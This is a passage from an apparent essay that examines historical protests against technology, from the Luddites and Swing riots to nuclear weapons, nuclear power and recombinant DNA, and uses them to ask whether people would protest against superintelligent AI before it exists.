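Wallace was probably right about the people who were arguing over the Singularity in 2006, and Hughes later said much the same about them. But in de Garis's story the violence starts only after household robots have alarmed ordinary people, and people who never followed that argument could still burn down a factory. The Luddites are therefore a fair reply to the claim that people do not fight over technology, but whether they are evidence for de Garis's forecast depends on what they were fighting about.

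### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddite movement began around Nottingham in 1811 and reached Yorkshire and Lancashire in early 1812. The Luddites were skilled workers who operated weaving and stocking-making machinery themselves. The writer Brian Merchant thought of them as more or less technologists and rejected the popular idea that they simply hated technology in two interviews, Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024) and Scientific American's *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*.

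In Nottinghamshire the Luddites broke stocking frames, which dated from the sixteenth century. They objected to employers who used the frames to make cheap, inferior goods and paid less than the customary rates. In Yorkshire the men who finished woollen cloth by hand attacked the shearing frames that could replace them, and in Lancashire the main target was the power loom. The Luddites also threatened magistrates and food merchants, which suggests that hunger motivated them as well as opposition to machinery.

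Soldiers fought the Luddites at two Lancashire mills, and Parliament made machine breaking a capital crime in 1812, although the poet Lord Byron spoke against the bill. After three Luddites ambushed and killed a mill owner near Huddersfield, the authorities hanged seventeen men at York in 1813, including the three killers, and transported many others to Australia. Scattered attacks continued until 1816.

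The Wikipedia passage also contained the common but false claim that Britain at one time had more troops fighting the Luddites than fighting Napoleon in Spain and Portugal. It seems to be a garbled version of a comparison by the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who wrote in 1952 that the 12,000 troops deployed against the Luddites outnumbered the army that Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. Twelve thousand was a large force to send against workers at home, but by 1812, when the Luddites were most active, Wellington had about 30,000 British soldiers at the battle of Salamanca alone.

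### Captain Swing

The Swing riots, which began in August 1830, were far larger. They were named after "Captain Swing", an invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) describes them as the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. Farm workers and village craftsmen set fires, demanded higher wages, and drove out the officials who ran poor relief. They also attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

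Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Labourers had always done it by hand with flails, mostly in winter when farms offered little other work, and it supplied up to half their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Unemployment was already about 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer on average, and the gap was about two points wider where the machines had spread.

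There were other causes. The weather in 1830 was bad, the harvest was poor, and news arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Enclosure, which turned common land into private farms, had already left many labourers with nowhere to graze a cow or a few sheep.

The government reacted slowly and then sent in the army. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities commuted most of them and hanged 19 people. Most of the rioting was over by April 1831. Voth and Caprettini, in their working paper *Rage Against the Machines* (2017, revised 2019), attribute much of the decline to the arrival of spring, when farmers needed workers again.

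### Did the machines cause the riots?

Caprettini and Voth located threshing machines by searching 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, printed between 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, mostly for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers who listed their customers. They added the machines mentioned in official surveys of agriculture, then compared the machines' locations with a database of the riots. Their data covered 9,674 parishes.

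The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one. After controlling for factors such as population density and distance from the first riot, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

The correlation could understate or overstate how much the machines provoked riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have decided not to buy a machine, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Or something else about a parish may have made both machines and riots more likely, which would make the effect look larger.

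Caprettini and Voth addressed this problem by using differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and wheat was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with a lot of clay therefore had fewer machines, for a reason unrelated to how rebellious their labourers were. Clay soil was not associated with population density, spending on the poor, the overall amount of land under cereals, or unrest before 1830. If parishes with less clay rioted more in 1830, the machines are the likely explanation.

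Parishes with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with none. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.4 riots per machine. This estimate is imprecise, and anything from about 3 to 10 would fit the data.

The estimate of six riots per machine is probably too high. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those, about one in nine, had appeared in the advertisements. If the same is true of machines in general, there were about nine machines for each one recorded, and the effect of each machine was closer to 0.7 riots. That is still more than twice the number of riots in an average parish.

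The method also assumes that soil affected the riots only through the machines. This may not be quite true, since the poor harvest of 1830 could have hit wheat-growing parishes differently from others, and the quiet years before 1830 don't rule that out. Voth and Caprettini calculated that such direct effects would have to account for about three quarters of the link between soil and riots before their result lost statistical significance. So the machines very probably caused some of the rioting, though how much is uncertain.

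The association between machines and riots also varied with labourers' other ways of making a living. It was only a third as strong in the half of the parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the other half, probably because people who lost their threshing work could move to the town. It was stronger where more of the common land had been enclosed. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes.

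Machines were also associated with more riots of other kinds, not just machine breaking. A labourer who had lost his winter wages might burn a barn or march on the overseer of the poor, so counting only broken machines would underestimate the reaction.

### What the riots achieved

Hobsbawm thought that the labourers of 1830 were the most successful machine breakers, since threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Voth and Caprettini tested this in their working paper by counting advertisements for threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853. A parish at the average distance from the riots, 32 kilometres, adopted 42% more of these machines than a parish where riots had occurred. Over the ten years after the riots, the more distant parish was also home to a third more people who registered patents.

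These results are less secure than the ones about the causes of the riots. The 2020 article leaves them out of its main text, and they rely on distance from the riots, which may be correlated with other differences between parishes, although Voth and Caprettini controlled for several. Newspaper advertisements may also undercount machines near the riots, because a farmer whose neighbour's machine had just been smashed might buy one and keep quiet about it.

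If the riots did delay the adoption of machines, they did so only where people rioted, while farmers elsewhere kept buying them. The riots may have had a larger effect on politics. The Duke of Wellington's government fell at the height of the unrest, and the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck have argued that the riots helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote.

### Machines that had already arrived

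Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, but farmers began to buy it in larger numbers only after 1810, and the Swing riots did not break out until 1830. By then labourers could see the machine in the barn and count the work they had lost to it, so they needed no expert to take them through the first three steps from hearing about a danger to acting on it. They rioted in the year when a bad harvest made the loss hardest to bear.

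To protest against an intelligence explosion before it happens, people have to believe that a machine nobody has built is coming soon, and care about it more than about the problems they already have. The machine breakers did neither, so they are weak evidence that anyone else will. They are better evidence about a soft takeoff in which people start losing their jobs to AI years before it becomes superintelligent, a fear discussed in a later section. Even then, protesters might attack the systems that replaced them and ignore recursive self-improvement.

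One could object that the distinction is too sharp. Merchant points out that the Luddites knew the machinery well enough to recognise what their employers intended by altering it, and a skilled worker could probably see that a new shearing frame would ruin him before it did. But he was looking months ahead, at a machine he understood, in a trade he had practised for years. Few people are in that position with a superintelligence, apart from the researchers trying to build it.

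Machine breaking is a better precedent for the beginning of de Garis's forecast than for the end. His assassins and arsonists are reacting to robots that already surround them, as the Luddites reacted to textile machines. His Terrans go to war because they fear that machines not yet built will exterminate humanity. Kaczynski is a closer precedent for that kind of violence, since he bombed people because of what he thought technology would turn humanity into. He acted alone, and over 18 years he persuaded hardly anyone to join him.

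## Atomic energy: public hints, wartime secrecy and later protest

With atomic energy, unlike the threshing machine, the warnings came decades before the invention. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had been studying radioactivity with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) count Soddy as the first person to alert the public to the danger. H. G. Wells named the danger in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which a world war fought with "atomic bombs" wrecks the great cities. Rutherford told an American audience that April that the kind of control over radioactive decay Wells imagined did not look at all promising.

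For the next twenty years the public heard about atomic energy mostly as a source of power. The physicist Francis Aston said in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. A newspaper had recently suggested suppressing any research that might release this energy, and Aston compared people who held that view to apelike ancestors grumbling about cooked food. In 1927 the Bishop of Ripon proposed, half jokingly, that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years, and some people supported him.

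The most famous physicists were discouraging about atomic energy. In 1933 Rutherford said that anyone who expected to use it with the means then available was "talking moonshine". Albert Einstein called the effort fruitless in 1934, and in 1936 Niels Bohr said that the goal seemed more remote as knowledge advanced. They had good reasons, since only about one in a hundred million protons fired at lithium caused a reaction, and the experiments used far more energy than they released. In private, Rutherford was less sure. Around 1930 he had told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that such experiments might one day matter to the country's defence.

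### Szilard's conspiracy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from the Nazis, saw a way around the problem in 1933. If a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, those could strike two more atoms, and so on. After about eighty perfect doublings, such a chain reaction would split roughly a kilogram of uranium, though Szilard did not yet know that uranium was the right element.

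*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and the versions he then had in mind were. They also suspected him of wanting money from the patent and disliked secrecy in science. Szilard predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late, which is close to Yudkowsky's later argument about fire alarms.

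News of fission, the splitting of a uranium atom by a neutron, reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep work on it quiet, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and preparing for it.

Szilard nearly succeeded anyway. In March his group and Fermi's found that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication if the majority wanted to. Leading British physicists supported the plan. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had already published the same finding and would not join. Joliot believed in open science, feared that rivals would publish first, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by two refugees. He had also learned of an American news release that seemed to give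 the secret away. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, high enough to convince many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly wrote to their governments.

### What a newspaper reader could know in 1940

By then the public had also heard about fission. The New York Times' *Vast Energy Freed by Uranium Atom* (1939) appeared on 31 January, though only on page 18. In February the news agency Science Service ran a headline about a possible explosive chain reaction. *Source of Power*, a newspaper article from that year, explained Otto Hahn's discovery of fission to readers in New Zealand.

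The coverage became more excited in 1940, largely because of William Laurence, a science reporter at the *New York Times*. In May he wrote about uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily. *New Chemical*, another New Zealand newspaper's summary of his story, claimed that a pound of it could yield as much power as five million pounds of coal, and would produce steam if simply put in cool water. That month Science News' *Will Atomic Power Release Come as Gigantic Explosion?* (1940) raised a more worrying possibility in its title. O’Neill (1940) discussed atomic power in *Enter Atomic Power*, published in *Harper's* in June, and Laurence returned to the subject in September with a magazine article, "The Atom Gives Up".

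An attentive reader could therefore have known that uranium atoms release enormous energy when they split, that each split might cause others, and that the result might be an explosion. The Waikato Times editorial *New Source of Power* (1940) even mentioned reports that German agents were seeking U-235, and asked whether it could be used in the current war or only in the distant future. It said the public would want to hear much more before becoming hopeful or afraid.

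She could not have known how soon a bomb was possible. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, concluded that separating enough U-235 for a bomb was feasible. American researchers found that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor, and that a reactor could make another explosive element, later named plutonium. All three results stayed secret. Before them, experts also thought a bomb was a distant prospect. Joliot's team expected industrial power long before weapons, and Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 generally thought any bomb would be a job for the next generation.

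Most readers who had heard of atomic bombs and thought them possible therefore had no reason to expect one soon. They had also been reading about radium-powered cars since 1903 without seeing one. By the summer of 1940 German troops had overrun France, and ordinary bombs were a much more pressing concern. Even someone who believed that an atomic bomb was coming would have struggled to know what to protest against, since an American ban would not have bound Germany. Szilard believed this earlier than anyone, and in 1939 he helped persuade Einstein to alert President Roosevelt, which led to a government committee on uranium research.

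### How the news stopped

Szilard kept trying to restrict publication while that committee did very little. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a finished thesis. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish his measurement of carbon, but gave way after a senior colleague intervened. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

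The physicists finally adopted general censorship after two researchers at Berkeley published a vital step towards plutonium in June 1940 without realising its importance. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to the editors of scientific journals and arranged for a committee to read papers on fission before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement. This restraint was voluntary, like the biologists' 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, but it applied only to publication, and the physicists continued their experiments.

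The government extended the silence to the press once the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, was under way. On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, the head of the Office of Censorship, sent editors a confidential note asking them not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing or any of several elements, including uranium. The note went to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction (2017). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also ordered libraries to report anyone who borrowed "The Atom Gives Up", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In 1945 he recruited Laurence as the project's official reporter, partly to stop him speculating in print. Laurence joked that Groves had to hire him or shoot him, according to Undark's *‘Atomic Bill’ and the Birth of the Bomb* (2017).

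Officials opened more than 1,500 leak investigations during the Manhattan Project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) ranks first the leak by John Raper, a Cleveland columnist who came across Los Alamos on holiday. In March 1944 Raper told his readers that New Mexico had a guarded "mystery city" of five or six thousand people run by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and that locals had heard huge explosions. He repeated guesses about poison gas and a beam that stopped aircraft engines, but did not mention atomic bombs. Groves considered having him drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

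A Los Alamos officer wrote at the time that everybody in nearby Santa Fe had known about some scientific project, but their curiosity died down after a few months without news. Secret projects were common in wartime, so people could infer little about what the laboratory was making from its secrecy. The best-informed potential protesters worked inside the project. In July 1945 about seventy of its scientists signed a petition, drafted by Szilard, against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms. The petition did not reach President Truman before the bombing.

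### Everybody knew, and few protested

On 6 August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb, and within hours the weapon was famous around the world. A national survey in the summer of 1946, described in Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart's *American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age* (1948), found that about 98% of American adults had heard of the bomb. Most thought there was a real danger of such bombs being used against the United States, but only a minority said they worried about it a great deal. Some said worrying would do no good, or that the government would find a defence.

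Public approval was also high. In August 1945, Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. In September, 69% thought the development of the bomb was a good thing and 17% thought it was a bad thing. By October 1947 those figures were 55% and 38%, so unease had grown, but it had not led to mass protest.

Scientists from the project were the first to organise. They lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy and won it in 1946, but failed to get international control. Most other Americans associated the bomb with victory over Japan, and until 1949 no other country had one. The Cold War then made opposition risky. Communist parties backed the best-known petition of the period, the Stockholm Appeal of 1950, so many people in the West saw signing it as disloyal.

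### Fallout

Mass protest came after fallout harmed people who were not targets. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected, and radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crewman died that September. Contaminated tuna caused alarm across Japan, and by the following year more than 30 million people there had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

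The movement spread to the countries doing the testing. In Britain the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began in 1958, and its Easter marches drew perhaps 100,000 people to London at their height. The same year, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. Volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the tests produced and cows passed on in their milk. In November 1961 women in dozens of American cities demonstrated for a day, and the organisers claimed that 50,000 took part. Laurence was unsympathetic to the campaign. In 1956 he wrote that a design with less fallout had "humanized" the hydrogen bomb.

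The protest began 51 years after Soddy's warning, about two decades after Szilard's, and nine years after Hiroshima. It was set off by the discovery that nuclear testing put radioactive material into fish, milk and children's bones, which a parent could worry about without expecting a nuclear war.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In August 1963 they signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protest movement much of the credit, because it made testing politically damaging. Other historians stress fear after the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and the wish of both superpowers to stop more countries from getting the bomb. These explanations are compatible, and the terms of the treaty suggest that protest mattered, because they banned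 the tests that spread the most fallout but allowed weapons development to continue underground. The United States carried out more than twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. The mass movement faded once the treaty had reduced fallout.

### Reactors

The second wave of protest was against nuclear power, which had supplied commercial electricity for nearly two decades before opposition became large. In February 1975 thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the plant was never finished. American police arrested 1,414 people at a demonstration in Seabrook, New Hampshire, in May 1977. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against switching on a completed reactor. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, about 200,000 people attended a rally in New York.

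Reactor building in the United States collapsed in the same years, but mostly before the biggest protests. The slump began in 1974, so neither Seabrook nor Three Mile Island can have caused it. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973, and they later cancelled every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had planned for, while interest rates and construction costs rose.

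Opponents did add to the costs. In 1971, campaigners won a court case over a reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, and the ruling forced regulators to examine environmental effects properly. Every year of delay meant another year of interest on a half-built plant. Seabrook's owner went bankrupt in 1988, and only one of the plant's two planned reactors ever ran. Economics probably explains most of the American collapse, with protest and the regulation it encouraged making a bad investment worse.

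France had many anti-nuclear protesters, and one died in a clash with police at Creys-Malville in 1977, but the government kept building reactors, which came to supply most of the country's electricity. French protesters had few ways into courts, parties and licensing hearings, and the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued in 1986 that differences in such access explained why protest had more effect in some countries than in others.

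### Why reactors frightened people

In the 1970s, cars killed tens of thousands of Americans a year and nuclear power killed hardly anyone. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues investigated why people still feared nuclear power so much. They asked 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business and service club and 15 risk experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth and cars first.

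When Slovic's team asked how many people each item would kill in an average year, the League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest figure, so they had not simply overestimated the deaths. But they thought roughly a hundred times as many people could die in a disastrous year. A hazard that kills ten people every year has the same expected deaths as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 10,000, but most people do not regard them as equal.

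In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic described a larger version with 81 hazards. People rated each on 18 characteristics, such as whether those exposed could control it and whether its effects were delayed. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so he used factor analysis to reduce them to a few underlying factors. The first, "dread", combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and unfair distribution of the risk. The second, "unknown risk", covered hazards that are new, invisible, slow to act and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored very high on both. Dread better predicted how risky laypeople thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted it regulated, whereas the experts' judgements followed expected deaths.

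The early samples were small and far from representative, and the strong correlations come from averaging many people's answers. Later researchers, notably Lennart Sjöberg in Sweden, found that the same characteristics explain much less of the difference between individuals. Still, the original result helps explain why the accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time, had such large political effects.

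A superintelligence would presumably score high on both of Slovic's factors. The atomic bomb anticipated in 1940 would have too, since it was new, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, yet hardly any newspaper readers did anything about it. Slovic asked people about hazards they already accepted as real, so his results are a better guide to how strongly people react to a danger they believe in than to when they start believing in it.

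Fear of nuclear power has also weakened. In Gallup's American polls, support for it fell to 44% in 2016, five years after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, but recovered to 61% by 2025, one point below its record high. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 59% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020. Germany, however, where the occupation at Wyhl had helped start a national anti-nuclear movement, closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

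## Recombinant DNA: a scientists' warning that became a local controversy and faded

In the 1970s, while opposition to nuclear power was growing, biologists warned the public about a technique they had just invented. They had learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave short "sticky" ends. Two pieces with matching ends will join, even if one comes from a bacterium and the other from a toad. The combined molecule is called recombinant DNA. Biologists usually attached the foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on, and put it into *Escherichia coli*. One altered cell could produce millions of copies of the gene overnight.

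*E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and it can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A strain with an added gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or with DNA from a virus that causes tumours, might infect a laboratory worker and spread. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with such a virus when a colleague, Robert Pollack, objected. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg put off further experiments because he could not be certain his staff were safe. He also knew that many people entering the field were biochemists, who treated viruses as chemicals and had never learned how microbiologists handle germs.

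### The moratorium and Asilomar

In the summer of 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The Academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. On 26 July 1974, *Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter asking scientists throughout the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about a "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done the first gene-splicing experiments in bacteria, were among them, and so were asking for a moratorium on their own work. Everyone seems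 to have observed the moratorium.

Time's *Doomsday* compared the moratorium to the physicists' attempt to stop publishing in 1939, but Szilard had wanted to keep the danger quiet, whereas Berg's committee announced it. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for biotechnology companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took the scientists' restraint as an admission of guilt, because they assumed nobody would accept limits on safe work. The moratorium was therefore more like Yudkowsky's fire alarm than a speech or a petition would have been, since the scientists were giving up experiments they wanted to do.

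About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the research should go ahead. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching the containment to the estimated risk, starting strictly and relaxing the rules as knowledge improved. Physical containment ranged from a ban on eating in the laboratory to airlocks and compulsory showers. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists thought some experiments, such as cloning genes for toxins, were too dangerous to do yet.

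The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. The air pressure in a P3 laboratory had to be lower than outside, so that air would leak in rather than out. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria with only about a one in 100 million chance of surviving in the environment, so a spill of a billion should leave about ten alive. The guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), so a private company could legally ignore them.

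The NIH released its recombinant DNA guidelines on 23 June 1976. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the release was front-page news but reactions were muted. But the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing the same day.

### Harvard and the mayor

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its biologists objected. Barbara Ackermann, a city councillor, learned of the plan at a meeting there. According to Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast episode from the Science History Institute, the night before the meeting she had watched *The Andromeda Strain*, a film in which a germ from space breaks through the seals of a supposedly secure government laboratory. Porter thought films had encouraged people to see superintelligence as a fantasy, but this one seems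 to have made a danger easier to believe in.

Ackermann told the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and Vellucci called for a public hearing. He had been feuding with Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. He also had relatives who washed glassware in university laboratories, so he knew that support staff would be exposed as well as professors.

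The hearing opened with school students singing "This Land Is Your Land" and went on past midnight. Vellucci told the witnesses not to use "the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. He demanded a guarantee that there was no risk, which no scientist could honestly give. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist whose research was at stake, said that no recombinant DNA experiment had produced a known dangerous organism, and that the risk was smaller than that of crossing a street. Councillor David Clem asked what Ptashne would do if he did produce one. Clem's question was reasonable because the technique was only a few years old and its users had agreed not to try the experiments they considered most dangerous, so a clean record was weak evidence of safety.

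Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT, said that people in his own laboratories got sick. He compared the NIH guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. He argued that scientists could decide which pipette to use, but that the people who paid for the research and bore the risk should decide whether to do it at all. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar, had been among the more cautious scientists there. In Cambridge she found that people thought she was unconcerned, and she had to explain that the guidelines were her response to the danger.

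The Harvard biologist George Wald, a Nobel laureate, also opposed the laboratory. Vellucci reasoned that if Nobel prizewinners disagreed, a layman would have to decide, and that he should side with the objectors. Disagreement among experts gives people an excuse to ignore superintelligence, as an earlier section described, but in Cambridge it had the opposite effect, probably because Harvard needed the city's permission. Doubt gives officials a reason to refuse a project that needs their approval, but it is a reason to leave a project alone if it will go ahead unless someone intervenes.

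Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA research in the city. Ptashne replied that the ban would stop nearly every experiment in Harvard's biochemistry department, including many that nobody had called dangerous. At a second meeting on 7 July, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments only. It later extended the moratorium by three months. The magazine, published by radical scientists, complained that less strictly contained work could continue, and called for a national moratorium.

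### The citizens' board

The council also set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter how he had chosen its members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral ones. He rejected a panel of scientists because he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and had not made up their minds. Instead he picked residents from different walks of life, including a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a businessman who had once been mayor. He listed nine people, though later accounts say seven or eight served. A few had medical training, but none did biological research.

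They met twice a week for more than four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Meanwhile biologists campaigned for their work, setting up street stalls and showing council representatives around their laboratories. One group of opponents wrote to a newspaper that people would at least die quickly in a nuclear accident, whereas a DNA accident might kill them slowly and painfully.

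The board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. P3 experiments would have to use bacteria that met at least the EK2 standard, and laboratories would have to monitor their workers' health and check whether altered organisms had escaped. The rules would apply to everyone in the city, whoever funded their research. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought these precautions would be enough for P4 experiments. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that both Meselson and Wald were impressed with the board, though they disagreed about the research.

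The council made almost all the recommendations law in February 1977. Vellucci tried once more for a complete ban and lost. He then joined a unanimous vote for the new rules, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition to them. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, quotes Ackermann's argument that if scientists couldn't do the work in their laboratories they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

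The Economist's *One city's concern* put the delay to research at Harvard and MIT at seven months. Less time was lost than that, because Harvard's P3 laboratories would not have been ready before May 1977 anyway, and only MIT had P3 laboratories it could have used sooner.

### Twelve bills

Hearings in Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York made a national law seem more urgent. In July 1976, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits had asked President Ford to extend the NIH guidelines to all recombinant DNA research, including private work. Federal agencies soon agreed to follow the guidelines, but none had clear authority to make every company do so. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978. The Carter administration drafted one, which Kennedy introduced in April 1977 and then radically rewrote.

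None of the bills passed. Members of Congress disagreed about penalties, how far to trust scientists, and whether a federal law should override local ones. Biologists wanted uniform rules, while some of their critics wanted cities to be free to set stricter ones. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the failure to such divisions. *Distillations* puts more weight on lobbying by scientists, who testified at many hearings. Both explanations are plausible, since lobbyists can stop a bill more easily when its supporters are quarrelling. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to read parts of the proposals, including heavy penalties. An acrimonious public forum two weeks later ended their remaining indifference.

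Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill in September 1977. Later versions were weaker, and Congress had dropped the matter by 1980. Meanwhile, officials had partly made up for the lack of legislation by using the powers that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration already had over private research.

### Why the alarm subsided

No accident happened. That alone was only mildly reassuring, for the reason Clem had given, but other evidence was accumulating. Infectious disease specialists, whom the molecular biologists had largely failed to consult when they wrote the guidelines, thought the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. It had lived in laboratories for decades and could no longer colonise the human gut. Biologists had also bred an even weaker strain that died on contact with bile, detergent or sunlight.

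Researchers tested the danger directly at Fort Detrick, a former biological weapons centre in Maryland. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. An opponent had sued to block the experiment and lost in March 1978. Kennedy had abandoned his bill by then, so this result can't explain why Congress lost interest, although the earlier expert opinion may.

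In January 1979 the NIH exempted many experiments from its rules and relaxed the rules for others. As a result, Harvard no longer needed its expensive laboratory and turned the space into offices.

The benefits were also becoming easier to see. In 1977 television news reported progress towards making insulin with altered bacteria, and people with diabetes could buy this insulin a few years later. When Biogen opened a laboratory in Cambridge in the early 1980s, Vellucci cut the ribbon and said he liked recombinant DNA experiments, particularly when they paid taxes.

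Clem, who became a property developer and built for biotechnology firms, told GBH News (*Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*, 2026) that companies came to Cambridge because it had settled its rules. Phillip Sharp, a co-founder of Biogen, agreed. Both men profited from the industry, but King, who did not, says much the same. Being near Harvard and MIT presumably mattered at least as much to the companies. But the opposition in Cambridge did not drive the technology away, and it may have helped to bring it there.

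### Downs's cycle

In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) had already described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which Americans lose interest in a public problem. The recombinant DNA controversy went through something like each stage.

1. **The pre-problem stage.** Experts are alarmed about a bad situation, but the public has not yet noticed it. For recombinant DNA this stage lasted only about a year, from mid-1973 to July 1974, and the harm was hypothetical.
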